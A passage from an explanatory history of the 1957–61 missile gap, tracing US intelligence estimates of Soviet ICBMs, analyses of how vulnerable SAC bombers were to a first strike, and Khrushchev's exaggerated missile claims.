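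Even the tests of the better missile were ambiguous. According to CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), about 80% of the Soviet ICBMs launched up to mid-1960 had flown reliably, but only six of the ten launched in the first four months of 1961 reached the target area. The estimators suggested that engineers had redesigned some components, that inexperienced crews were training, or possibly that the missile was new. Some of the missiles were in fact new R-16s. Training flights would instead have pointed to a growing force of R-7s.

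### Factory capacity

The agencies knew much less about production. They accepted Khrushchev's claim in early 1959 that the Soviet Union had begun building ICBMs in series. By June 1961 they had narrowed the search to a few large factories, most likely in Kuybyshev, but they did not know which one made the missiles or how many it had made.

So they worked out what a large factory could do. CIA assumed a peak of 10 to 15 missiles a month, which the factory would reach about 18 months after starting in early 1959. If output rose evenly to that peak and then held for a year, the total by mid-1961 would be

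½ × 18 × (10 to 15) + 12 × (10 to 15) = 210 to 315 missiles,

close to the 200 to 300 in the estimate. After subtracting missiles for tests, space launches and other uses, the estimators had 125 to 200 left for the operational force. The arithmetic is fine, but it gives the output of an efficient factory working without major interruptions on a missile that its government wanted in large numbers. The estimators warned that the real figure could be larger or smaller.

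The February 1960 estimate relied more on such assumptions. Its lower forecasts corresponded to the output of one factory, and its higher forecasts to the output of two. In August 1960 the Army's intelligence chief objected that nobody had evidence of any ICBMs beyond those the Soviet Union needed for research and development.

From late 1959 the agencies treated launchers rather than missiles as the bottleneck, because a launch site needs fuel storage, guidance equipment, communications, housing and, for the R-7, a railway line. In June 1961 they thought that a launch complex took 18 to 24 months to build and probably had four or six launchers. They assumed that the Soviet Union was completing 50 to 100 launchers a year, and justified this rate mainly by their "sense of the current tempo" of the programme. The Army and Navy replied that the evidence showed only that the Soviet Union could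 build at that rate.

### Soviet intentions

The agencies could not learn from tests or factories how many missiles the Soviet leaders wanted. Earlier estimates had mostly described what the Soviet Union could build. In the February 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (Office of the Historian, 1960), the agencies tried to judge what it intended to build.

The estimators started with American targets and calculated that 400 to 500 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 would give the Soviet Union a very high assurance of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. They rejected the idea that the Soviet Union was aiming for a force that large, because it would take a crash programme and they saw no sign of one. They settled on a smaller Soviet goal, a force big enough for deterrence and a pre-emptive attack, which they put at 140 to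 200 launchers.

This method was better than assuming the maximum, but it was partly circular. The estimators did not know which targets Soviet planners wanted to hit, how much damage they wanted to do or how sure they wanted to be of doing it. In June 1961 the CIA acknowledged that the agencies had used American criteria for all three. A Soviet government using those criteria would want hundreds of missiles, so the method tended to produce estimates that high.

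The Air Force, which stood to gain from high numbers, thought the Soviet Union wanted "decisive military superiority". Its forecast of 185 launchers for mid-1961 was within the majority's range, but it forecast 640 for mid-1963 and 880 for mid-1964, while the majority expected 350 to 450 for mid-1963. All the agencies had roughly the same evidence about tests and factories. They disagreed more about later years because those forecasts depended more on assumptions about Soviet motives.

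Few people in any agency doubted that the Soviet leaders wanted a large force quickly. In late 1960 Khrushchev privately told officials from allied countries that 300 missiles were enough to "destroy" the United States. The agencies took this as confirmation that he was thinking of hundreds of missiles, though the remark did not show how many he had or when he would have more.

### Why the agencies did not trust the lack of sightings

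U-2 aircraft flew over the Soviet Union only 24 times between 1956 and May 1960. They photographed both main test ranges but not most of the places where ICBMs might be, and Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. The last flight, which Soviet air defences shot down, was supposed to photograph suspected sites at Yur'ya and at Plesetsk, where the R-7 launchers were.

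An interagency group had meanwhile begun to check the Air Force's list of suspected launch sites. NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a memoir by a member of the group, describes analysts from the rival services reviewing about six locations a day. By 1960 the group had reviewed roughly 95 locations and could confirm only Tyuratam, the test range. It judged none of the others "probable" and listed four as "possible", including Plesetsk.

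The CIA's missile analysts also knew from American contractors what a large deployment would look like. Roland Inlow, who ran one of the agency's missile branches, estimated that building 500 operational missiles on the projected schedule would take up to 500,000 construction workers. Work on that scale would probably have left more traces than the analysts had found.

The agencies disagreed about what this lack of evidence meant. In the August 1960 estimate, the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the Army's intelligence chief argued that the failure to find sites was itself evidence, and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The Air Force thought Soviet secrecy had kept the sites hidden. Most of the other agencies took a position in between, and as late as June 1961 they wrote that they could not tell whether the force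 was small or merely hidden.

In the June estimate, the direct evidence supported a minimum of two to four operational complexes, or 8 to 24 launchers at four to six per complex. The majority then allowed for sites that American intelligence had probably missed and put the number of complexes at 10 to 15, which gave its forecast of 50 to 100 launchers. There was no good evidence for about three-quarters of the estimated force.

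Some allowance of this kind was reasonable, but probably not such a large one. Suppose that American cameras had covered only a quarter of the likely areas and that analysts would have recognized any site in the pictures. The chance of seeing none would have been 0.75³, or 42%, with three complexes and 0.75¹², or about 3%, with twelve. Finding nothing was therefore weak evidence against a small force but quite strong evidence against a large one. The calculation is too simple, since the Soviet Union could have put its sites where the U-2 had not been, and analysts who had never seen an operational site might have missed one. Still, the Army and Navy seem to have had the stronger argument.

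The Air Force's position was almost impossible to refute. It claimed reasonably good evidence of missiles in six areas and was watching about twenty more. Its June 1961 dissent said that if some of these turned out to be mistakes, "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them". Intelligence officers at SAC, the bomber command, went further and suggested that the Russians were hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

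### The estimates from 1957 to 1961

Forecasts of the Soviet missile force fell in steps. CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), written in May, records what the agencies had expected a year earlier. For mid-1961, the CIA had forecast 150 ICBMs on launchers, the Army and Navy 50, and the Air Force 200. For mid-1963, they had forecast 400, 200 and 700 respectively. The last estimate in the table, the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), dates from 21 September 1961.

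| Estimate | Main forecast | Dissents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1957 | 500 missiles by the end of 1962, or 1961 with a crash programme | None, according to Kaplan | Bird and Bird |
| December 1957 (SNIE 11-10-57) | First 10 between mid-1958 and mid-1959; 500 two or at most three years later | Army: shorter range at first. Joint Staff: ICBM tests not yet begun | CIA |
| May 1958 revision and August 1958 (NIE 11-5-58) | First 10 probably in 1959; 500 in 1961 or at the latest 1962 | None listed in the CIA's summary | CIA |
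| November and December 1958 | First 10 probably in 1959; 500 probably in 1962, possibly 1961 | None listed in the CIA's summary | CIA |
| February 1960 (NIE 11-8-59) | 140–200 launchers in mid-1961; 350–450 in mid-1963 | Army and Navy: about 140 in mid-1961. State and Joint Staff: towards 200. Air Force: 185, then 640 | Office of the Historian |
| August 1960 (NIE 11-8-60) | CIA director: 150 in mid-1961; 400 in mid-1963 | Army and Navy: 50, then 200. Air Force: 200, then 700. State, Joint Staff and the Pentagon's special operations office: between the CIA and the Air Force | Office of the Historian; CIA for mid-1961 |
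| June 1961 (NIE 11-8-61) | 50–100 in mid-1961; 150–300 in mid-1963 | Army and Navy: "a few", then 100–200. State: 75–125, then 200–450. Air Force: at least 120, then 550 | CIA; Bird and Bird |
| September 1961 (NIE 11-8/1-61) | 10–25 now; 75–125 in mid-1963 | Air Force: about 50 in mid-1961, then 250 | Office of the Historian |
| Later count | 4 in mid-1961; 91 in mid-1963 | | Bird and Bird |

The early rows give missiles at completed launch sites and the later rows give launchers, so the two are roughly comparable. Kaplan attributes the Army and Navy's very low figures to the February 1960 estimate, but the text of that estimate puts the two services' figures at about 140. They seem not to have dissented until August.

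The State Department's dissent in June 1961 was one of those that argued for a higher number, though its intelligence chief thought about 100 launchers much more likely than 200. He wanted the estimate to include 200 as the largest force the evidence allowed, because a president deciding whether his bombers were safe would need to know the worst case. That argument is fair as long as everyone who reads the estimate remembers that 200 is the worst case.

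### How the number fell

The first Corona satellite to return film, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. The photographs had much less detail, and analysts found no ICBM sites in them. The next successful mission, in December, photographed Plesetsk, but analysts did not firmly identify it as an R-7 base until 1962.

A second clue came from an accident in October 1960, when an R-16 exploded at Tyuratam during preparations for its first test. The explosion killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces, and many others. Moscow said he had died in an air crash. CIA analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into Tyuratam and gradually worked out that a new type of missile had blown up. If the Soviet Union was already replacing the R-7, it might not have built many of them.

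Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, gave the most direct testimony. He made contact with the CIA and British intelligence in 1960 and first met their officers in April 1961. In May, the CIA circulated a report in which he called the missile gap a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted people to believe the Soviet Union had a huge ICBM force when it had practically nothing. He added that it would eventually have a great many missiles.

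The agencies did not immediately accept his report. A footnote to the June estimate cited a clandestine source, very probably Penkovsky, who said senior Soviet officers had dismissed claims of hundreds of missiles as "idle talk". The main text kept the estimate of 50 to 100 launchers. One man's report could be wrong or planted, but it made Inlow re-examine the intelligence urgently collected over three years. He concluded that the evidence for Soviet missile production and deployment "really hadn't been much".

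Robert McNamara had reached a similar view before Penkovsky met anyone from the CIA. On 6 February 1961, about two weeks after becoming secretary of defense, he correctly told reporters at a background briefing that there was no missile gap. He later said he had spent much of that time studying satellite photographs with his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric. The NSA memoirist thought the intelligence agencies could have told Kennedy the same thing around the time of his inauguration, but this is hard to reconcile with their June estimate of a Soviet force of 50 to 100 ICBM launchers in the middle of the year. The United States had only 57 at the end of 1961, so a Soviet force of that size could well have been larger.

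Corona photographs settled the matter that summer. Those from June and July showed two ICBM complexes whose layout closely resembled one of the newer launch areas at Tyuratam. Analysts now knew what to look for and could rule out many of the places on their lists. By September they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be.

In *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 61*, General Charles Cabell, then the CIA's acting director, told the White House that the estimate of 50 to 100 was "probably too high" (Cabell, 1961). He explained that the agencies had expected a steady build-up of R-7s but now believed that the Soviet leaders had recognized how cumbersome the missile was and deliberately built only a few. Hyland's panel met again and concluded that there were no more than 25 operational launch pads.

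The new estimate of 21 September put the force at 10 to 25 launchers, but the Air Force still thought there had been about 50 in mid-1961. It argued that the R-7 had become available early and performed well in tests, so the Soviet Union must have deployed it in substantial numbers. The same inference from tests to deployment had misled most of the agencies in 1960. A month after the new estimate, Gilpatric announced publicly that American nuclear forces were superior.

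### What the four launchers were

The CIA's history gives four operational Soviet ICBM launchers for both mid-1960 and mid-1961. It does not list them, but they were almost certainly the R-7 pads at Plesetsk. The Soviet Union built six R-7 complexes in all, and the June 1961 estimate describes two large R-7-type pads at Tyuratam, which leaves four. Bird and Bird note that the Soviet Union deployed the R-7 at only one operational location.

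The count therefore appears to leave out the test range at Tyuratam, from which crews could have fired one or two more missiles in a war. The September estimate allowed for launchers there, so comparing its 10 to 25 with four slightly exaggerates the error. Measured against four, the estimate was still between two and six times too high, and the Air Force's figure was more than twelve times too high. The count of four also excludes the R-16 sites then under construction, bombers, submarines and missiles that could not reach the United States.

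### What the estimates got right

The agencies did much better on medium-range ballistic missiles (MRBMs), which could travel about 1,300 or 2,000 km. In August 1960 they forecast 250 launchers for mid-1961. In September 1961, with photographs of about 50 sites, they estimated 250 to 300. Some 200 to 250 of these were in a belt from the Baltic to southern Ukraine, within range of targets from Norway to Turkey. The rest faced the Middle East, Japan, Korea and Okinawa. The agencies had wrongly believed that the missiles were in mobile units, when most used fixed pads.

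Better evidence probably explains much of the better result. Soviet crews had fired these missiles often, and the agencies had good information on missile production and crew training. The agencies had also been right that the Soviet Union was putting a great deal of effort into missiles, but they had misjudged how much of that effort was going into missiles that could reach the United States. The Soviet missile threat to Western Europe was large and real, and the September estimate described it as "massive".

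The majority also got some details of the ICBM programme right. It dated the first Soviet ICBM capability to about 1 January 1960, roughly two weeks after the first R-7 unit went on alert. In June 1961 it correctly named Plesetsk as an operational base, though it wrongly added Polyarnyy Ural, where the Soviet Union had abandoned construction in 1959. The Army and Navy, whose estimate of the total was closest, thought the force had started later and doubted both sites, but they were wrong about Plesetsk, the force's only real base. Once the agencies had a sound starting figure, they forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and there were 91.

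### How some planners received the new number

Daniel Ellsberg was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, and he advised the Pentagon on nuclear war plans. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalls that in August 1961 General Thomas Power, the commander of Strategic Air Command, believed the Soviet Union had about a thousand ICBMs. That autumn, Ellsberg took the new figure to his RAND colleagues and told them the missile gap was about ten to one in America's favour. By his account, they mostly reacted with disbelief.

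Ellsberg published this account more than fifty years later, and he remembers the new figure as four, while the September estimate gave 10 to 25. He may have heard about the launchers that analysts could confirm, or the later count may have influenced his memory. The disbelief he describes is believable, however. Kaplan found that after 1958 the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors such as RAND, whose analysts then got most of their figures from the Air Force. To be cautious, they had tested their conclusions against an attack by only 150 or 250 Soviet missiles. Almost none of them knew that the Army and Navy had been forecasting 50.

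## Whether a small missile force could have disarmed the United States

RAND's analysts had a reason to worry about an attack by only 150 or 250 missiles. In the late 1950s most American nuclear striking power depended on bombers, which stood unprotected on a few dozen airfields. One thermonuclear warhead could wreck everything on an airfield. If Soviet missiles could hit all the airfields before the crews took off, it would hardly matter that the United States had ten times as many warheads. This is the best argument that the alarm after Sputnik was reasonable.

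A year before Sputnik, RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) examined a surprise attack on the Strategic Air Command (SAC). It concluded that even if SAC started with more and better aircraft than its enemy, the surviving force would be "relatively powerless". In one scenario, 500 Soviet heavy bombers attack in 1961. Radar detects them over the Arctic and only about 120 get through, but just 12% of SAC's aircraft take off ready for combat. The actual Soviet heavy bomber fleet in 1961 was about a quarter of that size, but RAND's analysts thought much smaller forces could do similar damage by flying around the radar.

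They recommended about fifty measures, such as better radar coverage to the south, faster take-offs and shelters for aircraft. Together these would cost about 5% of what the country already planned to spend on SAC and its defence. They took no position on whether SAC needed more bombers.

### The Gaither Report

Eisenhower heard a similar warning on 7 November 1957, four days after Sputnik 2, from a panel of outside experts. His science advisers had set up the panel that spring to study how to protect civilians in a nuclear war. H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who had helped found RAND, organized the work until he fell ill in September, and Robert Sprague and William Foster then took over. More than ninety people contributed. Paul Nitze, a former State Department official, and George Lincoln, an Army officer, wrote much of the text. Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production printed it in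 1976 as *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*.

The panel concluded that civilians' best protection was SAC's ability to strike back, and that this ability was in doubt. Soviet bombers could already catch SAC on the ground when international tension was low. By 1959 the Soviet Union might have ICBMs, against which SAC would be "almost completely vulnerable under present programs". The panel expected the critical period to last until 1961 or 1962, when the United States could have missile-warning radar and bombers ready to leave within 7 to 22 minutes.

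In the panel's timetable, Soviet bombers were just as exposed as American ones, so for the moment a surprise attack by either country might almost completely disarm the other. The panel thought that once SAC had an effective alert force, the United States might be stronger than it would ever be again, and that this could be the best time to negotiate.

The whole programme would cost $44.22 billion over five years, on top of a defence budget of $38 billion a year. The measures the panel valued most would cost $19.09 billion and included a faster alert, better warning, shelters for bombers, 600 ICBMs instead of the planned 80, and more Polaris missile submarines. The other $25.13 billion, more than half the total, was for air defence, fallout shelters and a system to protect cities from missiles, rather than for reducing SAC's vulnerability. Fallout shelters would not have saved any bombers,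 though the panel argued that they would also help deterrence by making American threats more believable.

The date of 1959 was the weakest part of the panel's assessment. The panel took its estimates from the intelligence agencies and complained of "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities, yet it called the next two years critical. In a foreword to the 1976 edition, the Joint Committee on Defense Production described the panel's view of Soviet capabilities as "unduly alarmist". That is a fair criticism of what the panel said about missiles, but its advice to keep bombers on alert was sound. SAC had begun doing this on 1 October, three days before Sputnik.

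### Wohlstetter's argument

Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist who had studied bomber bases for years, made the case in public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958), which *Foreign Affairs* published in January 1959. The paper attacked the common belief that two countries with hydrogen bombs automatically deter each other. A country deters an attack with the weapons it would have left afterwards, so comparing the two forces before a war does little to show whether either side is safe.

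He set out six hurdles for any force meant to strike back. It has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy its targets even if the enemy has shelters. Because the chances multiply, a hypothetical weapon with an 80% chance at each of the last five hurdles would have only a 33% chance of clearing all five.

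Wohlstetter also thought bombers would cost more to field than to destroy. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps $500 million over five years, and a Soviet missile that could destroy it might cost $16 million. Allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he put the cost ratio at about ten to one in the attacker's favour. He concluded that the United States could not make itself safe just by buying more bombers and bases.

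Wohlstetter wanted a protected force, and he thought that answering Soviet rockets with more American rockets confused deterrence with matching the enemy's ability to strike first. He particularly doubted the value of the Thor and Jupiter missiles that the United States was sending to Europe, because they would stand in the open within easy reach of Soviet weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* nevertheless cited him in support of a deterrent that was "overwhelming — not marginal".

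He gave no figure for the Soviet missile force, so the later count of four launchers does not refute his reasoning about bombers on airfields. But the count does weaken his forecast that the United States might be unable to deter an attack at some points in the 1960s, because the forecast relied on a "vast increase" in what the Soviet Union could deliver with little warning.

### The arithmetic of a first strike

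How many missiles an attacker needed depends mainly on how accurate and reliable they were. The chance that one working missile destroys a base is

p = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²),

where R is the lethal radius, the distance within which the warhead destroys parked bombers, and CEP is the radius within which half the missiles land. With reliability r and n missiles, the chance of destroying the base is

1 − (1 − rp)ⁿ.

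If R = 6 km, CEP = 5 km and r = 0.6, then p is 0.63. Allowing for failures, a single missile has a 38% chance of destroying its target, and five missiles have a 91% chance.

These values are close to the ones that officials used. RAND's analysts expected a one-megaton warhead to destroy unprotected bombers more than 4 nautical miles away. McMillan, in *Presentation by McMillan to Eisenhower*, assumed 60% reliability and a CEP of 3⅓ miles, and also allotted five missiles to each SAC base. The ratio of 4 to 3⅓ is 1.2, the same as 6 to 5, so he probably did much the same calculation.

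The result is fairly sensitive to accuracy. RAND thought the CEP of early Soviet missiles might be as low as 2 nautical miles but was more likely to be 5 or greater. With a lethal radius of 4 nautical miles, five missiles would have a 98% chance of destroying their target at the lower figure and 70% at the higher. A bigger warhead helps less than one might expect, because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield. Tripling the yield in the main example would let three missiles do nearly as well as five.

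According to RAND, SAC had 29 bases in the United States in 1956 and planned to have 55 in 1962. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 1960 that the alert force was on more than fifty American bases, up from about forty a year earlier, and that SAC had about seventy bases worldwide. At five missiles per base, an attacker would have needed about 200 missiles for the American bases in 1959, 250 in 1960, and 350 for all seventy worldwide. McMillan's total for 1959 was also 200, but he reserved 50 to 100 of those for air defence and communication centres, so he must have counted fewer bases.

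The table uses the same values for 50 bases, with the missiles divided among them as evenly as possible. It assumes one missile per launcher, no warning and every bomber on the ground.

| Soviet launchers | Where the number comes from | Bases destroyed, on average | Bases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Later count for mid-1961 | 1 or 2 | 48 or 49 |
| 10–25 | Estimate of September 1961 | 4–9 | 41–46 |
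| 50–100 | Estimate of June 1961 | 19–31 | 19–31 |
| 140–200 | Forecast of February 1960 for mid-1961 | 37–43 | 7–13 |
| 500 | Forecast of December 1957 for 1960–62 | Nearly all 50 | Fewer than 1 |

If the Soviet Union had built 500 launchers by 1961, the fear of a disarming strike would have been justified. With the four it had, it could have destroyed one or two airfields, but it would then have been at war with the American forces based at the others.

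Even with 250 missiles, the attacker would have had less than a 1% chance of destroying all 50 bases. At a 91% chance of destroying each base, four or five would have survived on average. A base typically held 15 B-52s or 45 B-47s, so roughly 70 to 200 bombers would have been left. For a 90% chance of destroying every base, the attacker would have needed 13 missiles per base, or 650 in all. These figures assume that missiles fail independently, but a shared fault could have ruined the whole attack.

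General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, gave the best-known number in January 1960, when he said that 300 missiles, only half of them ICBMs, could almost wipe out American nuclear forces in thirty minutes, according to Papers Past's *U.S. General Warns Of Soviet Strength*. Power (1964), in *Thomas S. Power Oral History Interview*, remembered the case as hypothetical and the number as 100 missiles delivered on target. The two versions may be compatible, since about 114 of 300 missiles would hit with the values used here. In the speech, Power also said that the United States was still strong enough to deter an attack, and he was arguing for money to keep bombers in the air. Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, had told Congress that even if the Soviets used every missile they could muster, they would not destroy enough American forces to make an attack rational.

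### Warning and alert

A missile aimed at an airfield achieves little if the bombers have left. The Strategic Air Command (1991) recorded that 11% of its bombers and tankers were on ground alert in 1957, 20% in 1959, a third in 1960 and half from July 1961. Crews aimed to be in the air within 15 minutes. Unlike missiles, bombers could be launched on an uncertain warning, because they could turn back if no further order came.

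Power was right that there was a hole in the defences. Ground alert worked well against Soviet bombers, which spent hours inside radar range, but poorly against missiles until the United States could detect them coming. The Air Force was still building its missile-warning radars in 1960. In *Vulnerability of SAC Bombers in Early 1960's*, a memorandum by Power's predecessor at SAC, LeMay (1959) expected the radars in 1962 and estimated that they would give up to 15 minutes' warning.

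Keeping bombers in the air avoided the problem, but few were flying on an ordinary day. Wohlstetter used SAC's flying hours to show that on average about 4% of the force was in the air, possibly rising to 6%, and some of those aircraft carried no bombs. Many people believed that a third of SAC was always flying. In a test in early 1959, SAC kept five armed B-52s in the air around the clock. The U.S. Navy's *Airborne Alert* (1960), a memorandum to its admirals, put the cost of flying 90 sorties a day for a year at $553 million. Eisenhower paid for spare engines and training so that SAC could mount such an alert in a crisis, but he refused to fly one continuously because it would wear out the force.

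This left SAC most exposed to an attack without a preceding crisis. But Wohlstetter argued that the Soviets might attack if they lost a local war, faced revolt in Eastern Europe or feared that the Americans were about to strike. All of these would probably have come with a crisis, when SAC would have put more bombers in the air. It is much harder to explain why Soviet leaders would have wanted to attack without one.

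### Dispersal and shelters

Spreading the bombers out gave an attacker more targets to hit. LeMay agreed in October 1956 to consider civilian airfields as well as military ones, according to the U.S. Air Force, and SAC later split each 45-aircraft B-52 wing into three. LeMay's 1959 memorandum estimated that dispersing the B-47s would add 120 targets and cost $100 million initially and $50 million a year.

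At five missiles per target, the attacker would have needed 600 more missiles, which would have cost $9.6 billion at Wohlstetter's price of $16 million each. His ten-to-one ratio applied to bombers concentrated on expensive bases, and it looks much too pessimistic for cheap dispersal to existing airfields. The Air Force nevertheless called dispersal a stopgap in a losing race, presumably because it expected the Soviet Union to keep adding missiles.

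Shelters reduced a warhead's lethal radius. McMillan allotted up to 30 missiles to each hardened missile site, compared with five to an ordinary bomber base. LeMay's staff estimated that shelters for 420 B-52s would cost $1.45 billion and worried about damaged runways and radiation. Hardening would also lose its value as missiles became more accurate. The Navy calculated that a 6.5-megaton warhead with a CEP of just over half a mile would have a 90% chance of destroying a hardened site, though no Soviet missile of the time was nearly that accurate.

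### Timing, bases abroad and submarines

Defenders of the existing force often said that the Soviet Union could not hit every base at once. The columnist Joseph Alsop counted 400 SAC bases in NATO countries alone. Wohlstetter replied that this figure was more than ten times too high. He also argued that missiles made timing easier, because planners could calculate flight times and schedule launches against Okinawa, Britain and Ohio so that the warheads landed almost together.

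He was right about missiles in general, but the R-7's long countdown made it a bad choice for the job. To fire 250 together, crews would have had to fuel them all on separate pads on the same day, which American intelligence might well have noticed. With four pads, the first explosions would have alerted the rest of SAC long before a second salvo was ready.

Bases abroad helped less than one might expect from their number. From October 1957 SAC rotated B-47s through Morocco, Britain and Spain, where crews stood on alert much closer to their targets. Wohlstetter calculated that the Soviet Union could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive power on nearby bases as at intercontinental range, and that those bases would have hardly any warning. The large Soviet force of medium-range missiles made this a real danger in Britain. Morocco and most aircraft carriers at sea were beyond the missiles'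 range.

The submarine *George Washington* took 16 Polaris missiles on patrol in November 1960. The U.S. Navy argued that no first strike could destroy the whole submarine force, because an enemy might sink one submarine but could not sink all of them at once. The Navy was competing with the Air Force for money, but Wohlstetter mostly agreed with it on this point. He questioned whether orders would reach the submarines and whether their small warheads could destroy sheltered targets. One submarine was a much weaker deterrent than SAC, but it meant that a strike on land bases could not completely disarm the United States.

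It is harder to settle how much retaliation would have been enough to deter a Soviet attack. Wohlstetter pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. The Navy replied that those deaths were spread over years, and that no Soviet government would knowingly accept even one 500-kiloton explosion over Moscow. The Navy probably had the stronger argument. In September 1961 American planners expected SAC's alert force alone to kill 37% of the Soviet population, or about 80 million people. A quarter of that force could still have killed about as many Soviet people as the war had.

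### When the danger could have been real

To disarm the United States with missiles, the Soviet Union needed a few hundred launchers at a time when SAC had no missile warning, few bombers in the air and no support from missile submarines. SAC was this vulnerable from about 1959 to late 1960, and partly so until the warning radars were working. The Soviet Union never had enough launchers in that period, and still had only four in mid-1961.

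By mid-1963 the Soviet Union had 91 missiles. By the same calculation, they could have destroyed about 29 of 50 bases if every bomber had stayed on the ground, but by then half of SAC's bombers were on alert and Polaris submarines were at sea. If the Soviet government had built R-7s as fast as the 1957 forecast allowed, the winter of 1960–61 could have been very dangerous.

The United States may have been more vulnerable to a bomber attack a little earlier. Before October 1957 SAC had no regular ground alert, and radar cover had large gaps. But the smallest attack RAND examined used 56 bombers, and the Soviet Union had at most 53 heavy bombers at the end of 1957. It could have added medium bombers on one-way flights, but only by sending nearly everything it had and relying on nobody noticing.

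## How Khrushchev used the impression of missile strength

The Soviet Union never had enough launchers for a disarming strike, but Khrushchev could benefit from its missiles without firing any. He needed Western leaders to believe that a war over a local dispute would destroy American cities, and from late 1957 he encouraged that belief by talking about missiles he mostly did not have. In the RAND study *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy*, Horelick and Rush (1965) examined this as an attempt to deceive the West for political gain, comparing what Soviet leaders threatened to do with what they could have done.

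### How the bluff worked

Khrushchev's claims were believable partly because an important one had been true. Some Americans doubted the Soviet announcement of an ICBM in August 1957, but Sputnik, which anyone could track, then proved that the rocket existed. Khrushchev went on to use the satellites as evidence of a large missile force, although they did not prove that he had one and outsiders could not count the missiles. In November 1957 he told the American publisher William Randolph Hearst Jr. that the Soviet Union could launch ten or twenty satellites tomorrow, simply by replacing the warheads on its missiles with instruments.

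In January 1959 a Soviet probe meant to hit the moon missed it by about 6,000 km and went into orbit around the sun. Khrushchev said that a country able to send a rocket that far could hit any spot on earth "without fail", and his defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, cited the probe as proof that Soviet ICBMs were "exceedingly accurate".

Secrecy kept people from checking the rest. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which monitored Soviet media for the United States, found just one article that gave technical data for an actual Soviet ICBM (*Soviet Propaganda Treatment of the USSR's Strategic Rocket Capability*, 1959). An engineer captain had written in a paramilitary society's journal that the missile could fly more than 8,000 km and would land within 10 to 20 km of its target. He was about right on range and, if anything, understated the accuracy. By April 1959 no senior official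 had repeated his figures, and Khrushchev had not given a number of missiles in any public statement on production. But that November, Khrushchev told Soviet journalists that a factory he had visited had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year.

Khrushchev's most important claim also became stronger in translation. In early 1959 he said that the Soviet Union had organized "serial production" of ICBMs. A Soviet engineer visiting the United States explained that serial production was a stage between building prototypes and mass production. A factory making R-7s in small batches would have fitted that description, so the claim may have been literally true. But the official Soviet translation service soon changed "serial" to "volume", and an American estimate that November quoted Khrushchev as saying "mass production", according to Bird and Bird. CIA analysts had already accepted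 in June that mass production had begun.

Khrushchev noticed that some Western leaders now believed his claims without proof. In a speech at Ryazan on 13 February 1959, he said that they had begun to doubt his claim about missile production but had quickly stopped, reasoning that it must be true if the Russians had said so.

The Soviet Union had used a cruder trick at an air show in 1955. CIA historians think it flew the same ten Bison bombers past the stands in different formations, so that observers believed there were at least twice as many. That trick required showing ten real aircraft, whereas Khrushchev could exaggerate the missile force without showing any launchers.

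### The claims and the launchers

The first R-7 unit went on alert on 15 December 1959, so Khrushchev made most of his best-known claims when the Soviet Union had no ICBM ready for war. *Khrushchev on Nuclear Strategy* (Gallagher and Southard, 1960), a CIA study, collected his statements on the subject.

| Date and occasion | Khrushchev's claim | Soviet ICBM launchers on alert | Source for the claim |
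|---|---|---|---|
| 22 November 1957, interview with Hearst | The Soviet Union has the "absolute weapon" and has outstripped the United States | 0 | Gallagher and Southard |
| 14 November 1958, outline of the seven-year plan | ICBM production has been "successfully set up" | 0 | Foreign Broadcast Information Service |
| 1 December 1958, talk with Senator Hubert Humphrey | The Soviet Union has missiles to deliver hydrogen bombs anywhere it chooses | 0 | Gallagher and Southard |
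| 27 January 1959, party congress | "Serial production" of ICBMs has been organized | 0 | Foreign Broadcast Information Service |
| 14 January 1960, speech to the Supreme Soviet | The Soviet Union is "several years ahead" in mass-producing ICBMs of various types | No more than 4 | Gallagher and Southard |

Khrushchev's claim of January 1960 was the furthest from the truth. The Soviet Union had one type of ICBM in service, and the first American Atlas had gone on alert before it. He also said that Soviet missile sites had backups, and backups for the backups, so that some would survive any surprise attack. But the operational pads were all at Plesetsk, and an R-7 took most of a day to prepare. According to a history reprinted by the military history website Weapons and Warfare, he boasted on another occasion that missiles were coming out "like sausages from a machine", and later admitted that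 the R-7 had been "only a symbolic counterthreat to the United States".

Khrushchev was more careful than his reputation suggests. Gallagher and Southard concluded that he had never claimed an advantage big enough to win a general war with acceptable losses. He usually said that both sides could destroy each other, and he admitted that the Soviet Union would suffer "great calamities". In June 1959 he told Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador to Moscow, that 30 billion rubles spent on missiles over five or six years would let him destroy every industrial centre in the United States and Europe, but added that he was talking about potential. Gallagher and Southard took this as a sign that he was not racing to build a huge force. They were right, though the agencies' formal estimate a few weeks later still forecast a much larger force than he built.

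Soviet archives support the view that Khrushchev wanted to avoid a war. Craig and Radchenko (2018), in *MAD, not Marx*, trace the change in his thinking to the mid-1950s, when Soviet physicists told him that a large nuclear war would annihilate the countries fighting it. He kept threatening war but was convinced that it must never happen. Besides serving as coercion, his missile claims might discourage an American attack while the Soviet Union was weak, and they helped him justify the cuts in the armed forces that he announced in the same speech of January 1960.

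### What the bluff was for in Berlin

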